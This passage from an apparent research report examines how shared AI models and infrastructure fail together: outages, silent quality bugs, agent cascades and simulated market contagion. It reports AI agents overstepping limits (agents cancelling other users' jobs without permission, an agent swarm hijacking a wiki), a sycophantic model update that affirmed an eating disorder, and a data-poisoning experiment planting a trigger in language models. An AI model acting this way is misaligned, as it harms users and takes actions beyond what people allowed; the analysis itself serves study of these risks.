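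Building an ensemble could also cost more than it is worth. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media, and a central developer would have to collect both. To include human recruiters' judgement, it would have to ask every recruiter about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of automating. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether ensembles are feasible.

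Even when an ensemble is feasible, it can't supply information that all its models lack. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person, and finds that this depends on why the models fail.

Suppose 1% of applicants are well qualified but have an unusual background, and a developer trains its models on records of 100 past applicants. The chance that none of the 100 had that background is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none did, every model may reject such people, however many models the developer trains. The developer would need 459 records to reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, and about 229 more for each further tenfold reduction. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this logarithmic growth in the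 amount of data. They studied separate models for separate firms, but averaging models doesn't help either, because ten models trained without any such applicants contain no more information about them than one does.

If the data are good enough and a model fails someone because of chance events during training, retraining it with different random choices may produce a model that classifies that person correctly. Cohen and colleagues also point out that, under certain assumptions, two models trained on separate halves of the data can be less likely to both fail a person than a single model trained on all the data is to fail her, even though each of the two is less accurate.

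Firms that build on the same foundation model share another source of error. Suppose half of the base models a developer might train would misread an applicant's résumé. The chance that five firms all misread it is about 3% if each uses a separately trained base model, but 50% if they share one. More generally, let *q* be the probability that a product built on a given base model fails the applicant. With a shared base model, the chance that *k* products all fail the applicant is the average of *q*ᵏ over the possible base models. With separate base models, the chance is (the average of *q*)ᵏ, which is never larger.

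Each of the five firms could fine-tune the shared model on its own records, but this won't necessarily remove the misreading if it comes from the base model. A work sample or a trial day gives a firm information that the shared model doesn't have. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to encourage firms to look for such information, because a firm that notices good candidates its rivals overlook can hire them.

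## Single faults that reach many applications at once

Employers that share a hiring model may reject the same people for years without noticing. Other faults in shared components take effect within minutes and affect products that have nothing else in common. Records of such faults are the most direct evidence for premise 3, that applications with a common model fail together, and also show how much damage the faults caused.

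The damage depends partly on how soon someone notices the fault. People notice an outage at once, but a silent fault leaves the application running and can last much longer. A fault that corrupts 1% of answers for six weeks affects about as many answers as a total outage of ten hours, and people may act on the corrupted ones.

### Outages at a provider

On the night of 9 June 2025, an automatic update to the operating system on OpenAI's rented servers cut many of them off from the network. OpenAI reported that, at the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. Engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly and had to reinstall the servers' software. Full recovery took more than 15 hours.

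One downstream product affected was Prepr, which companies use to manage their websites. Its AI features stopped, and Prepr declared them fully restored after 19 hours and 51 minutes, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025). That was about ten hours after OpenAI had recovered, though Prepr's staff may have just updated the notice the next morning. Only the AI features were out, so customers could presumably still edit their websites by hand.

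Other outages were much shorter. Two weeks later, a badly written routing rule sent requests to the wrong servers, and most requests to OpenAI's main chat API failed for 13 minutes until engineers removed the rule (OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025)).

Three rival providers had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Anthropic reported errors in Claude at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and the problem ended at 9:16, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex failed for some users from about 7:43. OpenAI corrected a routing error about half an hour later, but more errors followed, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok was out for three hours and 37 minutes, as eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports.

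The programming tool Cursor also went down and blamed the Grok and Claude outages, according to 9to5Google. Cursor offers models from several companies, but two of those companies' models had failed at once. Duke University warned its staff and students about ChatGPT, Codex and other services that rely on OpenAI's models, and then about Claude (Duke OIT's *AI* (2026)).

Two of the three outages probably had the same cause. SpaceXAI, the company that now runs Grok, blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is one of those partners and rents SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). But Anthropic blamed only "infrastructure", and neither company has confirmed the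 link. No public evidence connects ChatGPT's routing error to the Memphis failure. Some people suggested that users of the failed services had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make its outage a cascade.

The outages may also have coincided by chance. Suppose each of three providers has a three-hour outage once a month, at a random time. All three would be down together only about once in 1,600 years. But companies change their systems mostly during working hours. If all the outages fell within the same 2,000 hours of the year, the three would coincide about once in 86 years. If Claude and Grok went down for a single reason, the chance that an unrelated ChatGPT outage would overlap with theirs is about 3.5%, which is unlikely but not enough to prove a connection.

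### Failures one layer down

Applications can also stop while every model is working. Just before midnight on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find DynamoDB, one of Amazon's cloud databases, in its northern Virginia region. Several copies of a program keep the database's internet addresses up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses for the database.

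Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but by then the system that starts new servers had too large a backlog to catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for this. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The messaging app Signal stopped, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. The AI search service Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed Amazon. According to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*, the monitoring site DownDetector received more than 17 million reports about 3,500 organisations.

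A month later, a fault at Cloudflare made the rival chatbots ChatGPT and Claude unreachable, so someone who kept Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost both. Cloudflare's network, which speeds up pages and blocks attacks, sits between visitors and about 20% of the world's websites. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) lists Shopify among the other services affected, and Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) adds X and New Jersey's public transport website.

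A change to database permissions caused the outage by doubling the size of a file used to recognise bots. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the file exceeded a size limit in the software that reads it, causing that software to crash. The company generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. At first some of the files were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. After about three hours they put back an older file, which restored most traffic, and everything was normal less than three hours later.

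The same file also caused Cloudflare's older software to give every visitor a bot score of zero. That software didn't crash or report an error, but websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away real people.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 made the model flatter users more, though the service kept running. OpenAI rates replies on several measures in post-training, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check.

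The new version of ChatGPT praised users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. When one person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, it replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. People tend to like flattery, so the user trial rewarded the same thing as the faulty training measure and was more likely to pass the model than to reveal the problem.

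OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users noticed quickly because the flattery was crude, and a smaller shift in the same direction might have gone on for months.

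The case is stronger evidence that one fault can reach many people than that it can reach many applications. OpenAI describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Developers who used a fixed version of the model through the API didn't receive the update, so they had some protection that ChatGPT users lacked.

### Faults that users noticed before the provider

Claude users began complaining of worse answers in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs (Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*). Some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the software picked lower-quality responses too often (The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude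 quality drop*).

The routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour (Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*). A faulty upgrade also made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed it (Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). Anthropic announced fixes for all the causes on 12 September and closed the incident five days later (Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025)). The problems had lasted about a month, far longer than any of the outages above. A company whose product ran on Claude could easily have spent that month looking for the fault in its own instructions or database.

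It happened again in 2026, when users complained about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for six weeks. Three unrelated product changes in March and April caused the problems, each affecting different users at different times (InfoQ, *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, 2026). One change was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself (Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

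Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that the agent had started editing code before reading enough of it, according to LeadDev. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals warned the code might be dangerously poor. These faults were in Claude Code and not in the models, so they affected only one application. The 2025 bugs were below the application level and could also affect other companies' products.

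### Poisoned data and a compromised component

People who tamper with a shared component usually want the fault to stay hidden. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on data poisoning, which means planting harmful documents in a model's training data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to make them produce gibberish in response to a certain cue. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

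Larger training sets may therefore give less protection than developers had assumed. But the experiment left open whether the result holds for leading models, which have far more than 13 billion weights, or for behaviour more complex and harmful than gibberish. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to keep track of vulnerabilities such as poisoning even when they can't yet measure them. Ordinary tests may miss a planted fault because it has no effect until the cue appears.

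The closest real case involves a network of Russian propaganda websites called Pravda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Other researchers later found a rate of about 5%, and concluded that chatbots used these sites mainly when reliable sources had little on a subject. The false claims reached competing companies' products, but probably through web searches more than through poisoned training data.

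Attackers have done more damage through the ordinary software that surrounds the models. LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application send requests to models from many providers in the same format. On 24 March 2026, attackers who had compromised a security tool used by the project published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. At the time, developers were downloading LiteLLM millions of times a day. The site that distributed the malicious versions blocked them after a few hours. They were discovered because the attackers had made a programming mistake that crashed a developer's computer. Without that mistake, the theft could have continued unnoticed for much longer.

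Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, said it was one of thousands of companies affected. Removing the bad versions didn't fully end the incident, because a thief can use a stolen key until its owner replaces it.

### Models that users lose

A provider or a government can also withdraw a working model. Users notice at once and usually get some warning. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Some had grown attached to the model and protested. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so the decision didn't stop their applications.

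A company can lose access to a model much faster. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes programming tools, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it at the time. Windsurf looked for other companies that could supply Claude and offered its customers Google's Gemini at a discount.

The largest case in 2026 began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within days. The Pentagon, which used Claude in classified systems, had six months to comply. Newspapers reported that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the order. A federal judge in California temporarily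 blocked the order in late March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon measure.

The State Department's experience suggests that an organisation can quickly replace the model behind a simple chatbot when another provider is available. Replacing a model inside systems that need security approval and special training is much harder. A withdrawal can also be permanent, unlike an outage, so a fallback that works for only six hours is not enough.

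### Where staged release fails

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then extends it to everyone. If the version crashes for the first 1% of users, it never reaches the rest. Barrett and colleagues recommend staged release among other controls, and after the 13-minute failure OpenAI promised to use it for network changes.

The GPT-4o trial failed because of what it measured, not its size. If users normally complain about 2% of answers and a new version raises this to 2.1%, a provider needs about 315,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. ChatGPT produces that many very quickly. But counting complaints won't reveal a fault that makes users happier with their answers, however large the trial.

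Staged release also takes time. Cloudflare sent its bot file to the whole network every few minutes because attackers keep changing their methods, and a slow rollout would have left its customers exposed. Even when engineers catch a bad version early, they have to be able to prevent it from being reinstalled. On 25 July 2026, OpenAI reversed a faulty configuration that had prevented people from logging in. OpenAI (2026) explained that a bug in the deployment system then disabled the block on that configuration, and the system automatically reinstalled the configuration about an hour and a half later. Engineers had to remove it again.

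### Where a second provider fails

An application with a second provider can send its requests there when the first goes down. Spare capacity at a single provider can also serve as a fallback. During the Amazon outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although the copies lagged behind the originals in Virginia. News reports seldom name applications that switched successfully, because their users had few problems to report, so the public record probably makes fallbacks look less effective than they are.

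Moving traffic away from one fault can run into a second. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance at an infrastructure provider went wrong and disrupted OpenAI's services. OpenAI began moving traffic to other regions after about an hour. Later, the provider's automatic defences against attacks started dropping traffic in those regions too, and the disruption lasted nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026).

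The second provider may also depend on the same data centre or network as the first, as Claude and Grok probably did in September. An application may need different instructions for a different model, so its developer has to test the backup before an emergency. Some developers use LiteLLM to make switching easier, but it holds the keys to every provider they use, so the attack in March put all of those keys at risk. A second provider also doesn't automatically protect against a silent fault, because the software switches only when it detects a failure.

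### Where manual fallback fails

The simplest fallback is to have people do the work. Suppose the electricity supplier gets 100 questions an hour, of which the chatbot answers 90 and staff answer 10. In an emergency, staff can answer 20. A three-hour outage then leaves 240 questions unanswered, which the supplier can probably clear up the next day. After a week without the chatbot, more than 13,000 would be waiting. Having staff take over therefore protects the supplier better against a short outage than against the permanent loss of a model.

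Staff also need equipment that still works. Many companies run their call centres on Amazon Connect, which the October outage disrupted. Callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. An electricity supplier with such a call centre could have lost its telephones and its chatbot together. According to Akamai, engineers' written instructions for switching systems by hand relied on Amazon controls that had stopped responding. Amazon's own support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty program there kept legitimate customers out.

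Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that companies can't judge the risk of another joint failure unless providers explain what went wrong. After 3 September, customers still didn't know whether their main model and their backup had failed for the same reason.

### Serious harm and inconvenience

The AI outages mostly caused inconvenience by the EU AI Act's standard for a serious incident. People lost working time and companies lost some business, but services came back within a day and no death or serious injury has become public. The OECD's incident monitor counted a Claude outage in July 2026 as an incident, although OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) records no injury, violation of rights or other significant harm, and notes that Claude isn't critical infrastructure. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*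 (2026) treats the loss of access on 3 September as a direct harm in itself.

The LiteLLM attack did serious harm to at least some companies, because criminals who steal keys and data can keep using them after the fault is fixed. The GPT-4o update may have done serious harm to a few vulnerable people, but nobody has counted them. The harm done by the silent faults in Claude is also unclear. A programmer who accepted flawed code that month may not have found the flaw yet, or may have blamed himself. The public record therefore supports the claim that outages have done little serious harm better than it supports the same claim about silent faults.

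Software that doesn't use a foundation model has already caused worse disruption. When the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update in July 2024, hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Engineers had to repair many of the computers by hand. The mistake was as ordinary as the ones at OpenAI and Cloudflare, but it did more harm because the software ran on machines that hospitals and airlines could not do without.

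## How failures spread between AI agents and through financial markets

In a cascade, a failure passes from one application to the next, unlike a provider's outage, which reaches all its customers directly. AI agents make cascades easier because they act on what other agents write and do, often without a person seeing it first.

### How one agent's mistake becomes another's

Suppose the electricity supplier replaces its chatbot with four agents. One summarises the regulator's notices, one keeps the database of rules, one answers customers and one schedules disconnections. The first agent misreads the date on which a winter ban on disconnections begins. The database agent has no obvious reason to check the summary against the notice, so it records the wrong date. The customer agent then gives customers that date, and the scheduling agent cuts some of them off. To keep up with the flood of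 complaints, the customer agent starts closing older cases, including some from people with unrelated emergencies. The mistake has now changed the conditions in which the agents work and harmed people who had nothing to do with the ban.

Each of the three later agents could have caught the mistake. If each has an independent 50% chance of catching it, the mistake gets past all three 12.5% of the time. If each leaves the checking to the others and has only a 10% chance, it gets past them 73% of the time. If all three run on the same model, so that either all of them catch it or none does, and the chance of catching it is 50%, it gets past them half the time.

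How far a cascade spreads depends on how many new failures each failure causes. If the average is *r*, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

failures, as long as *r* is below 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9, so a small weakening of the checks can double the damage in a system that is already fragile. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until there is nothing left to fail.

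*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as happened with the supplier's agents. In conflict, agents with different goals obstruct one another. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by keeping prices high. It also lists seven risk factors, three of which appear in the electricity example: information asymmetries (the database agent never saw the notice), network effects (the error followed the links between agents) and destabilising dynamics (the complaints made the service worse, which would bring more complaints). The list describes how such failures can happen but doesn't indicate how common they are.

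### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. They call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also happens in teams of AI agents.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis, so the agents could not meet both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

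In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model, that couldn't communicate with one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

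A higher score doesn't always mean a better program, since a program that treated everybody would have caught every case. The teams' programs saved money. But according to the task description, a missed case was fatal, and a single agent with the same instructions usually spent more to miss fewer cases.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects. Most of this drop appeared only when the researchers accounted for attempted fixes, so testing was not enough unless the agents also tried to fix the problem. One weakness of this evidence is that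 the model reading the logs already had the number of patients each program had missed, which may have influenced its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

More reviewing didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. At the electricity supplier, one agent would check that no disconnection broke the law, even if the mistake was another agent's.

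The explanation worked less well on a second task, a program that recommended news articles. Teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another job. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

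### Agents that compete for the same resource

The agents in those teams all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They built 77 scenarios in four settings, tested up to five models in each, and compared the teams with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

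In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of overnight jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens but the budget was 100 million, so the most important jobs had to take priority. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that couldn't. Larger teams scored lower partly because they used more of the budget on jobs they never finished. Many agents also did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16.

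Some agents were too active instead. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, so scoring agents on that total would have rewarded them for taking people's resources without consent.

In another setting, agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. The requests reached the agent that placed the order 94% to 99% of the time, but that agent had read them by the time it ordered only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a software lock that prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request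 in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of ordinary reruns. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference, because that agent could still order before reading its messages.

Separate agents don't always do worse than a coordinator. In the clinic scenarios, every slot was full, and agents had to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. Opus 5's teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases and its coordinator in 84.3%. Often, an agent on the team had all the information it needed but still didn't book the patient. When Paliskara and colleagues told the team's agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%.

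AI agents that never communicate can still interfere with one another by making the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this with groups of nine agents. Each agent chose which resource to request, and each group had at most eight jobs to complete. The researchers put a number in each agent's instructions, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each agent. With the model Sol, agents requested resource A almost equally often in both cases (160 and 158 times out of 216), but groups with a shared number completed 5.1 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. This suggests that the shortfall came from agents in the same group making the same choice together. Gemini gave similar results, while Haiku's agents chose A regardless of the numbers.

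Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared agents with people directly. They gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take and a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but didn't all settle on one road. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

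### Failures among agents in use

These experiments all took place in artificial settings, mostly designed to create a conflict. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of correlated failures among agents in real-world use.

Paliskara and colleagues cite two incidents made public since then that involved groups of agents. One is what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts downloadable models. In the other, which Reuters revealed in September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring. Paliskara and colleagues describe both as serious harm by agents that shared the goal of solving a security task. The incidents are evidence that a group of agents can fail together outside a simulation, but they don't show that one agent's failure caused the next, or that agents belonging to separate companies failed together, as a systemic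 cascade would require.

### How selling leads to more selling

Financial markets offer much older evidence of cascades. A loss can spread between traders who never exchange messages or owe one another money, because every sale affects a price they all see.

Suppose many investors' trading programs read the same worrying news about a bank, reach similar conclusions and sell its shares on the same morning. With few buyers, the price falls by 4%. Other investors have rules that make them sell after a loss or when prices become unusually volatile, and their sales push the price down another 2%. That triggers more of these rules, and the price falls a further 1%, and so on. The falls add up to 8%, twice the original drop. Economists call it a fire sale when investors have to sell quickly at whatever price they can get. Anyone who still holds the shares loses money too, including people who never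 believed the news.

Trading by formula spread losses through financial markets before foundation models existed. In October 1987, investors were managing $60 billion to $90 billion of American shares with "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell, and those sales added to the crash. In August 2007, several computer-driven funds with similar holdings sold at the same time and drove down the prices of one another's shares. Foundation models could add to the danger if they lead many more investors to similar opinions, or if agents carry out in seconds decisions that people used to consider for a week.

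### What regulators have observed and what they fear

Regulators have good evidence that financial companies are adopting AI and buying it from the same few suppliers. The European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which found that banks and asset managers increasingly use AI to assess borrowers, detect fraud and manage portfolios, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). About 20% of EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, roughly 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Financial companies can be exposed to the same risk even when they use AI for different tasks. The study also points out that banks can be exposed indirectly, by lending to companies whose own business depends on AI.

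The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) likewise warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers", which it lists with cyber threats as an operational risk. This reliance mainly exposes firms to shared outages and attacks. There is much less evidence for the separate danger that many firms will sell at once. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said that nearly nine in ten large euro area banks use generative AI but that most uses involve limited autonomy. Agents are only beginning to gain more discretion in areas such as trading strategy. Lagarde was concerned that many firms with similar models could react in the same way.

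The Bank of England gave the same warning in April 2025, saying that AI-based traders could take "increasingly correlated positions" and "amplify shocks" (quoted in BlockEden.xyz, 2026). However, a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that foundation models accounted for 17% of British financial firms' uses of AI, and that only 2% of all AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

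In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of financial authorities from the largest economies, named correlated trading and dependence on outside suppliers among the main dangers of AI. It also warned that "limited data on AI usage" made them hard to monitor, according to Global Relay's *FSB report highlights need to minimise AI risk to financial stability*. Scientific advisers to the ESRB (2025), the EU's board for systemic risk, add that AI learns from past data and so struggles with rare events it hasn't seen, which may lead it to take too much risk.

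Statistics about automated trading can make the use of foundation models look further along than it is. According to an ECB research bulletin, trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, but most of the programs involved are probably specialised ones that do a single job very fast.

### A simulated market with AI-managed savings

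No regulator can yet observe large numbers of savers' agents selling together, so the best available numbers come from simulation. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models a market in the shares of 20 large American companies, where some of the investors are agents that manage people's savings. Each agent forms a view of the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks the client's risk and trades. In the main version, the agents hold 5% of the market. Half of them reduce their holdings when prices become volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli generated the underlying price movements by joining random stretches of real ones from 1990 to 2022, which keeps turbulent periods intact.

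Kohli first calculates how many independent opinions such a market contains. Let *H* be the chance that two randomly chosen agents use the same provider, *ρ* the share of a model's view that it has in common with rival models, and *h* the share of an agent's view that comes from its client's own circumstances. The average correlation between two agents' views is then

(1 − *h*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*].

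By the same logic as the variance formula for 100 applications, the effective number of independent agents approaches 1 divided by this correlation as the number of agents grows. With *H* at 0.66 (from figures on chatbot use), *ρ* at 0.48 and *h* at 0.4, the correlation is 0.49, so millions of agents are equivalent to about two independent investors. Even if no two agents used the same provider, they would be equivalent to only 3.5, because rival models have so much in common.

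The two-investor estimate depends heavily on *h*, for which Kohli has no measurement. If *h* is 0.2, the estimate falls to 1.5, and if *h* is 0.9, it rises to 12. So the existence of a limit is more certain than its size.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) measures a similar limit in dollars. It estimates that a firm with one agent would need $2,245 of capital to cover severe losses. With 256 independent agents, the firm would need only $153 per agent, because many good results would offset a few bad ones. If all 256 shared a base model, the firm would need $782 per agent.

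Kohli's multiplier for simultaneous selling has the same form as the sum for cascades above. An initial price fall of Δ*p*₀ grows to

Δ*p*₀/(1 − *κ*), where *κ* = *πελα*/*D*.

Here *α* is the agents' share of the market, *π* is the share of their money under automatic selling rules, *ε* is how much those rules sell for a given fall, *λ* is how strongly sales move the price, and *D* is the market's depth, meaning how much trading it can absorb. If *κ* is 0.5, the initial fall doubles. If the agents' share reaches *D*/(*πελ*), *κ* is 1 and the selling would never stop by itself.

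That formula assumes that twice as many sales move the price twice as far. Studies of real markets suggest that moving the price twice as far takes about four times as many sales, and when Kohli used this rule in the full simulation, the selling always died out. Kohli also ran a harsher version that kept the original assumption, gave every agent automatic rules and let agents hold up to 20% of the market. Even then, the estimated *κ* reached only 0.06, which would turn a 1% fall into a 1.06% fall. If that estimate is right, most of the damage in this market comes from agents reacting together to the same turbulence, and little from one sale setting off the next, which makes it closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade.

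The damage grows as agents hold more of the market. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, agents caused prices to fall by at least 0.6% when they held 1% of the market, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers that review each client once a month, although the comparison is rough (at a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82 ± 0.79). Average volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only that would miss these larger falls.

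Surprisingly, the falls were no larger when every agent used the same provider. Agents that favour some shares over others mostly move money from one company to another. If a million agents prefer Apple to Boeing, Apple rises and Boeing falls, but the market as a whole stays roughly where it was. The whole market falls when agents sell everything at once, and in the simulation they did so because of their risk rules, whichever model they used.

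Kohli concludes that similar models lead to crowding in particular shares instead. The simulation supports this less strongly than it supports the finding about the whole market. Replacing today's dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced measured crowding by only 1% to 5%, with a margin of error of three points. Giving more weight to clients' own circumstances reduced it by 10% to 15%. Similar views seem to cause crowding, but adding providers barely makes the views less similar.

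The number of providers matters much more when one of them makes a mistake. Kohli fed false bad news to a single provider for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when 80% of agents used that provider, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten providers with equal shares. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many there were.

Kohli also replayed real crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents made the 2020 crash about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In 2008, the market's low was 1.5 percentage points higher than without them, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom. Agents with such rules would therefore be most dangerous in a sudden crash.

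These figures are illustrations more than forecasts. The simulated agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The other investors in the simulation neither seek out bargains, which would soften a fall, nor sell ahead of the agents, which would worsen it. Nobody knows what share of the market such agents will hold.

### How language models behave as traders

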